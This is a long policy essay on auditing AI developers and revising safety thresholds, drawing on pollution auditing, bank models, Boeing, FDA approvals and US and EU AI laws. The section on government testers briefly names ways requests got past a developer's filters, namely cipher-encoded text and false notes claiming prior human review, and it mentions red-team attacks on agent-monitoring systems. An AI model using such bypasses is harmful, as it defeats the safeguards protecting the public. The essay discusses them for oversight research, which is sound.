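Clustering on the passing side of a limit is easy to test for. In a narrow band around the limit, roughly as many honest results should fall outside as inside. If 40 results lie within half a percentage point of the pass mark and both sides are equally likely, 32 or more will be passes by chance about once in 11,000 times. But honest results can cluster too. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just below an export limit, without falsifying anything. An independent re-test can distinguish honest clustering from falsification, because it will confirm a real narrow pass and contradict an invented one.

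An audit of a control should start with a list of everything the control is supposed to cover. Anthropic's biological filters were off for its contractors' conversations. Testing the filters with dangerous prompts would not have revealed this, because they worked wherever they ran, but comparing the number of conversations with the number of filter checks probably would have. After discovering the gap, Anthropic retroactively revised its risk assessment for known chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

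A second reviewer can audit admission decisions by judging a random sample of old applications without seeing the original outcomes. If the two reviewers disagree on 30 applications out of 100, admission depends heavily on who reviews the application. To audit use after admission, the auditor compares actual activity with what was approved. A firm with 75 approved users should not be sending requests from 300 devices, and a data centre that declared 700 chips should not draw enough power for 2,000.

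### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All of these audits depend on auditors who report what they find. The best evidence on how to get truthful reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures air and water pollution. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

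*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They also assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. In unannounced visits called back-checks, staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned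 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found that only 41% met the limit and 19% were in the band.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Only 56% of readings were actually within it, so about a third of the passes were false. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, and by the same calculation about 8% of its passes were false. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

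Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the regulator was likely to act on honest reports only when pollution was far above the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

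The size of the average reduction is less certain than the effect on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for much of the reduction, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

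The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The other changes probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, for instance, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluation has the same conflict of interest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying and rotating reviewers would not be enough to solve this.

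Back-checks could work better for AI than for pollution, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, while a chimney's emissions change between visits. If a second team repeats a random 20% of the tests, an auditor who falsifies five results has a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, and an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier models than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year. Very few organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and they may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors face high start-up costs. A regulator could assign approved evaluators by lot every two or three years and pay them from a levy on developers. Even if there were only three evaluators, a developer could no longer reward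 a lenient one with the next contract.

Paying for accuracy needs more care. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same standard procedures, but two competent AI testers can get very different results if one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. Rewarding agreement would encourage both to use the same weak method. It would be safer to pay a bonus for any dangerous ability that one tester finds and the other can reproduce.

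The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity after a bad report, while American AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to release a model. An accurate report on a model may therefore change nothing. Voluntary audits may also miss the worst cases. About 30% of the plants in Gujarat submitted no report in a given year, and under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been overrepresented among those that didn't report.

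### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. From 2007, German banks could use their own models, with the regulator's approval, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined data on individual loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the paper found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. A 2014 draft reports that loans made under the new model-based approach defaulted more often than other loans but required significantly less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which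 suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

Researchers could detect the understatement because loans default often enough to compare predictions with results. An AI regulator can't wait for enough catastrophes to do the same, but it can check the more common events that a risk estimate depends on. If a developer predicts that its filter will miss one dangerous request in 1,000, an auditor can send it several thousand such requests and count the misses. The auditor can also check whether estimates are lowest where a low estimate benefits the developer most.

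In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues argue for simpler and more transparent rules. For AI, that would favour training compute over risk estimates, even though compute is less closely linked to harm. Bank regulators later chose a compromise in the final Basel III rules, under which a bank's models can't reduce its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give. An AI regulator could similarly let developers relax some safeguards based on their own risk estimates, while requiring a minimum set of them for every model above a compute or capability threshold.

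### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA, which certifies aircraft, has long let selected Boeing employees check parts of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing has more engineers than the FAA and knows the designs better, but these employees depend on Boeing for their careers.

For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. An early safety assessment gave a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

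The understatement became widely known only after crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the FAA didn't learn of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived possible undue pressure.

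An auditor could have found two of these warnings without a flight test. One was that the assessment assumed 0.6 degrees while the final design allowed 2.5, which a list of every change since the assessment would have shown. The other was the survey. A regulator that relies on a developer's employees could survey them itself every year and give them a way to report pressure without going through their managers.

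### Government testers

Two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, test AI models before release. Developers cooperate with them voluntarily. Rozen and Godoy of Reuters report that CAISI, which already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, added Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft in May 2026.

Their best-documented work is an audit of controls. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company gave both bodies versions of its models ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards. Testers could first find out what the model could do, then whether the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic also shared internal documents and its filters' scores for each message, so testers could see how close an attack came to succeeding.

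They found serious weaknesses. Requests could get past an early filter if they were written in cipher or included false notes claiming that a human had already reviewed them. One general-purpose attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because a patch would have left similar attacks possible. CAISI helped OpenAI investigate a flaw in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites.

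These results show that outside testers with deep access find things that developers miss. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the public accounts come mainly from the companies, which have an obvious reason to describe flaws they have fixed. A developer can also leave a tester out, as Anthropic did with the UK institute for Mythos 5.1.

### METR and the redacted evidence

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's research threshold, is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from AI companies. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw that computing. METR would probably survive the loss, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, but a smaller evaluator might not.

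METR audits the systems that monitor companies' AI agents and the reasoning behind companies' decisions. In separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, testers attacked these monitoring systems and found new vulnerabilities at both companies. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report on automated research partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR acknowledges that it did not check whether Anthropic was right to omit the non-public evidence behind the report.

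The limits of this arrangement became clear in November. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, states that METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, so it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

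METR estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that the redactions make the public rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The most important omission is the analysis of bottlenecks, which thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* noted was missing. METR saw nothing that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view had changed several times as it received more detail. Outsiders can't form a second opinion on this question, though one would be especially useful.

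Redactions were a much smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, with a few exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November study covered how Anthropic improves its models, which competitors would like to know. Companies may therefore tolerate open audits of safeguards more readily than open audits of research speed.

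### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share details of the architecture after an internal review if the risk justifies it.

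The publication terms are better than those of the November study, which was a separate project. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August report, needs approval to publish.

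Being inside the company helps most with audits of controls and decisions. Unlike an outside tester who has only a copy of the model, an embedded evaluator can see whether a filter was running, read what staff wrote before the company issued a risk report, and ask why staff expressed more concern in an early draft than in the final version.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main flaw is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. The arrangement also differs in scale. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and expects reading internal documents to take up most of their time. Krell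 is right if the six try to read everything, but they could cover a large company thinly by sampling at random. If 5% of safety decisions had a serious flaw, a random sample of 60 decisions would include at least one flawed decision 95% of the time.

An audit power is useful only if someone uses it. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August risk report but had not. METR later reviewed two sections of the report anyway. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, which may make reviews less dependent on one company's initiative.

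### Federal research centres as assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the classified cyber threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

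These centres have secure facilities and experience with classified work, and their contracts restrict work for outside clients, so they don't depend on developers' money. According to the proposal, another assessor would add time and expense, but both would be manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. Time may be the tighter constraint, since the government gets early access for 30 days at most.

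The proposal deals with the conflict of interest between developer and assessor better than the one between assessor and government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell such an important customer that its threshold was badly designed. One remedy would be for a laboratory with a different sponsor, such as the Energy Department, to repeat a random fifth of the assessments.

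### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Site visits | Report to the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Central fund | Random draw | The same, plus back-checks | Report to the regulator |
| CAISI and UK institute | Governments | Governments, if the company agrees | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Companies have described many of the findings |
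| METR's November study | Donors | Anthropic invited METR | Internal data and interviews | METR, after broad redactions |
| METR's embedded team | Donors | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Close to an employee's | METR, after narrow redactions |
| Research centres (proposed) | Federal government | Defense Department | Models under classified assessment | Probably very limited |

None of the AI arrangements combines independent funding, an auditor the developer didn't choose, deep access and free publication. The embedded team comes closest, and its main weakness is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. A law could fix that by requiring large developers to admit evaluators whom a public body selects and pays, without changing the team's daily work.

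### Security and confidentiality

Developers' strongest objection to publishing the evidence is that it could make the danger worse. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the November redactions make METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

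Competition is a convincing reason to redact a description of a new training method. It is a less convincing reason to redact summary figures, because a company that learns a rival's progress has doubled does not learn how to double its own. Yet KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. If evidence must stay private, a second evaluator or a government body could read it and state publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. A company could also publish the evidence once its competitors have moved on to newer methods.

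Another objection is that evaluators who work with several companies could carry secrets between them. METR keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, including those on other Anthropic projects. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have access to information about unreleased models, and they use code names. These measures reduce accidental leaks, but they would not stop evaluators who later joined a rival from sharing what they know. Contracts could impose a waiting period, but that would make it harder to recruit from an already small group of experts.

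Outside evaluators also give hackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. The incidents are a good reason not to send secret data to a small nonprofit, but a weaker reason not to let its staff read the data on the developer's own computers, as the embedded team does.

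The hardest disputes will be over whether a particular redaction protects a secret or Anthropic's reputation. METR can protest in public, but readers can't judge the protest without seeing what Anthropic removed. An arbitrator whom both sides accept could read the removed passage, order Anthropic to restore it if it falls outside the agreed categories, and publish how many redactions fell outside them.

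## Revising a threshold under pressure

A threshold can become wrong as models, tests and estimates of harm change, so any rule that sets one needs a procedure for revising it. Pressure to revise usually comes from those who want the threshold loosened. A refused company knows what it lost, while people who would be harmed by a mistaken approval rarely know it in advance, so regulators hear far more complaints about strict rules than about lax ones.

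### Seven ways to loosen a gate

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Higher number | In 2018, Congress raised the size at which US banks automatically face stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion |
| Narrower definition | New York dropped a clause covering small models trained on the output of larger ones |
| Changed test | The US drug regulator approved an Alzheimer's drug on the evidence of brain scans instead of patients' symptoms |
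| Exemption | The EU spares many AI products that are on sale before its rules start |
| Postponement | The EU moved the start of those rules by 12 to 16 months |
| Weaker enforcement | New York cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million |
| Discretion in place of a rule | US officials now review sales of H200 chips to China case by case |

A higher number is the easiest change to notice. The others can admit just as many applicants while the headline figure stays the same.

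A compute threshold can also become looser without being changed, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that algorithmic progress improved language models as much as doubling their training compute every nine months. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in October 2023. At that pace, 37 months of progress would bring a 17-fold gain, so a developer could now get the performance that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP gave then from about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The article therefore recommends pairing any compute threshold with a mechanism for updating it.

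Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, but one meant to catch only the few most advanced models may have to rise as training runs grow.

### Correction or concession

When someone proposes changing a threshold, it is most useful to ask whether the evidence about risk has changed or only the cost of complying. Under the cost-benefit rule, the limit on the probability of harm is 1% when *L*, the loss from a harmful admission, is 99 times *B*, the benefit of a safe one. If better evidence shows that *L* is only 49 times *B*, the limit rises to 2%, and loosening the threshold to match is a correction.

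If the estimates haven't changed and companies only object to the expense, moving to 2% is a concession. It may still be a good decision, since customers pay part of the compliance costs. But the regulator should then announce that it will tolerate more harm and explain what the public gets in return.

Two further checks help with mixed cases. The first is whether the change fits the stated reason. If the stated reason is that a rule is too vague, the natural correction is to make it more precise. The second is whether the rule can work at all, since requiring a certificate that nobody is yet qualified to issue protects no one.

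### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made it illegal to release a covered AI model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm.

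Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, after what National Law Review calls massive pushback from technology industry groups. A year later he signed SB 53, written by the same senator, Scott Wiener. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) gives the final text. New York went through a similar sequence in a few months.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
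|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Illegal | No ban | Illegal | No ban |
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | All that train a covered model | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those that spent over $100 million on training compute | Those with revenue over $500 million |
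| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The criticism was reasonable, and evidence from 2026 later supported it. But SB 53 kept the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and removed the ban, so it still left out the smaller models and did not block the release of any model.

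A better argument for SB 53 is that in 2024 the state had little evidence on which to base a refusal. "Unreasonable risk" had no numerical definition, and developers did not have to disclose enough for anyone to choose one. Disclosure could supply that evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, made transparency central to its advice and urged lawmakers to plan for replacing a threshold's metric as well as its value. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly described the opposite worry, that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jumped.

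Judged by the evidence, dropping the release ban was a concession, because nothing learned between the two bills suggested that frontier models were safer than legislators had thought. In May 2025 Anthropic began using special filters against biological weapons because it could no longer rule out the danger.

Some of the changes made the law stricter, though. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training compute cost over $100 million. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips at 40% of their rated speed, so a model trained with just over that much compute would have been exempt once the price of a chip-hour fell below about $1.42. SB 53 has no cost condition. It also narrows the exemption for giving out information that is already public. SB 1047 would have let developers count information available from smaller AI models as public, but SB 53 counts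 only sources that are not general-purpose AI models.

SB 53 has a weaker process for updating the compute threshold than SB 1047 proposed. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the threshold from 2027, and the old number would have stayed in force if the agency missed the date. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The department must consider two sensible criteria, whether a developer can tell in advance if the law covers it and whether outsiders can check. It must also keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". This requirement creates pressure to raise the threshold as the frontier advances, even if the models no longer covered are as dangerous as before.

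### The RAISE Act in New York

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a release ban. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by an AI model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it (New York State Senate, 2025). The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, or sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

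Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a complete rewrite. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her proposal was nearly a copy of SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if it was not changed. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

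Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no release ban, and its list of remedies no longer includes court orders. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two narrower definitions may matter as much as the fines. The original covered models made by *distillation* (training a small model on a larger one's output) if the compute cost over $5 million. The amended act drops this provision, which directly addressed small models that inherit dangerous abilities. The move from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold also frees well-funded start-ups with little revenue from the heaviest duties. The main penalty clause doesn't cover these start-ups either, and SB 53 has the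 same gap.

The best argument for the amendments is consistency. A company can follow one set of rules in two states at lower cost, and New York loses little if the rules are equally good. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul also argued the original version was not specific enough. Her criticism was fair, because two honest developers could disagree completely about what "unreasonable" meant. But legislators could have fixed that by defining an unreasonable risk, perhaps as a probability or a test result. The amendments instead deleted the ban, which removed the vague term but also the protection.

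New York kept some provisions that California lacks, including the 72-hour deadline and a requirement that large developers describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office, funded by a levy on those developers, can write further rules. Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file before they may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This is formally a condition for access, but developers meet it by filing paperwork, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

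### The EU's postponement

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they do certain sensitive work, such as screening job applicants or helping to run critical infrastructure, or if they are safety components of products like medical devices. Providers must assess these systems against the Act's requirements before selling them, so this part of the Act is also an access gate, separate from the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold for general-purpose models.

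The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Commission had proposed the delay, citing missing technical standards, national authorities that did not yet exist, and rising costs. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

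This postponement has a stronger justification than the American changes, although nobody showed that the systems were less risky. A company could not easily prove compliance with standards that did not exist, or get a certificate from a body that no government had appointed. Public bodies are partly to blame because they missed their own deadlines. This is awkward because it means that officials can postpone a rule by failing to prepare for it.

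The Commission first wanted the start date to depend on when standards were ready. Members of the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates for predictability, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. A fixed date is safer for the public because slow work on standards cannot automatically delay it. But if the standards are still unfinished when the date arrives, the pressure for another postponement will be hard to resist.

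The delay will permanently exempt some products. The Act does not apply to most high-risk systems that reach the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and one lawful sale also exempts later copies of the same model. A company that starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Giving every exempted system a deadline for compliance would be a simple improvement.

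The same regulation loosened other parts of the Act. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The regulation also moved machinery to separate rules, which the Commission must bring up to a matching level of protection by August 2028. It tightened one part of the Act in response to evidence of harm. AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent had spread widely, and the regulation has banned them since 2 December 2026.

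### Review deadlines for medicines

Drug approval offers much better evidence about what happens when a gatekeeper speeds up. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses the money to hire more reviewers and commits to deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by Congress's audit office. Manufacturers later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the roughly seven years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, that difference could easily be due to chance.

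*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA review deadline with drugs approved at other times. Approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal (95% interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA officials disputed some of the data, and the interval is too wide to estimate the size of the effect precisely. A 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The drugs were not randomly assigned to approval times, so the link may arise because riskier drugs are harder to review and take until the deadline.

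Faster review also saved lives. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee system was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn was 56,000 years. These figures convert economic gains into years of life, so they depend on the model more than a count of patients would. Still, subtracting the highest loss from the lowest gain leaves a net benefit of 84,000 years.

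The two findings are compatible, because hiring more reviewers can speed up decisions without making them worse, while a fixed deadline can make reviewers rush cases that need more time. An AI regulator could use company fees to hire reviewers and set a target time for the average case, but let them extend a difficult one if they give a reason. The fees should not depend on approval. FDA fees don't, but the agency renegotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years, which gives companies regular influence over the agency's priorities.

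### Aduhelm and accelerated approval

The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a *surrogate*, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, if the company runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA created this route in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, when many patients would have died waiting years for survival data.

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm showed how a weak application can succeed through this route. The company stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis indicated that they would fail. A later analysis with more data found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial found no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one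 was uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, on the grounds that it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency had changed the test for approval since the vote, with no change in the trial data. It had told its advisers that it was not relying on amyloid as a surrogate for clinical benefit, and three of them resigned after the approval.

The best argument for the FDA's decision is that Alzheimer's patients had few options and could not wait. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, later gave the FDA's surrogate some support by slowing decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people. That result does not show that Aduhelm worked, and 41% of patients on Aduhelm's high dose had brain swelling or bleeding on scans, compared with 10% on the placebo. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for it. In January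 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so whether it works will remain unknown.

Accelerated approval often leaves it unclear for years whether a drug helps patients. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in only 20 cases (43%), although the FDA had converted 29 to full approval.

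Most safety tests for AI models are also surrogates. For example, a score on a hacking benchmark stands in for real attacks. A regulator should check a new surrogate against cases with known outcomes before accepting it, and should choose the measure before seeing the applicant's results.

### Bank capital after 2008

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators sharply raised the amount of capital, or shareholders' money, that banks must have. Banks argued then, and still argue, that requiring more capital reduces lending.

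Good evidence supports a short-run version of that claim. In 2011, European regulators told selected banks to raise a key capital ratio to 9%. They chose the largest banks within each country, so some chosen banks were smaller than unchosen banks in other countries, which allowed a fair comparison between the two groups. Gropp and colleagues, in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (2019), found that the chosen banks met the target by cutting loans and other risky assets instead of raising equity. Firms that relied on those banks then invested less and grew more slowly.

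The long-run cost of requiring more bank capital looks small next to the cost of a crisis. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, estimated that each extra percentage point of capital lowers national output by 0.09%, and that a typical banking crisis costs a total of 63% of a year's output. An extra point therefore pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.09 / 63, or 0.14 percentage points, which is one fewer crisis every 700 years.

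In 2018, Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face stricter standards, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Mid-sized banks had lobbied for the change, arguing that they were much simpler than the largest Wall Street banks and that the failure of one would not endanger the financial system. The Congressional Budget Office warned that the change would slightly increase the chance of a large bank failing.

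Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion of assets, failed in March 2023. The government guaranteed all its deposits to stop a wider panic, so the failure of a mid-sized bank did threaten the system. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors and the looser rules. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of its required stock of easily sold assets in December 2022, which would have forced the bank to act. The earlier rules might still not have saved it, because it faced a sudden run on its deposits and was most vulnerable to rising interest rates, which the official stress tests of the time did not emphasise.

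A second relaxation is easier to defend as a correction. The leverage ratio requires capital in proportion to everything a bank holds, so it treats a US government bond like a risky loan. In the market turmoil of March 2020, regulators worried that this discouraged banks from trading government bonds just when others needed to sell. They finalised a lower requirement for the largest banks in November 2025. When they proposed the change, they estimated that it would reduce required capital by $210 billion at the banks but by only $13 billion at their parent companies, so most of the money would stay inside the groups. The evidence showed a flaw in the measure, but that alone does not establish that so large a cut was justified.

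### Procedures for a revision

Published reasons help only if they come early and support the change. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a large developer to justify a material change to its safety framework within 30 days of making it. A developer could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. A regulator should publish its reason before a change takes effect and say which estimate has changed. The published reason for vetoing SB 1047, for example, did not support the veto, because it was an argument for a wider law.

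Advance notice of a change gives critics time to respond and companies time to plan. The EU's postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it moved. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money a year earlier than they needed to, while those that had counted on a delay benefited. If this happens often, fewer companies will prepare on time. A rule could bar postponements in the last six months before a deadline, except in an emergency.

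Approval by an outside body works if that body can reject the change. The FDA's advisers had no such power, and the agency avoided their objection by switching to a question it had not asked them. The EU has a firmer arrangement for its 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. The Commission can change the number without a new law, but Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months, or within six if they extend the period.

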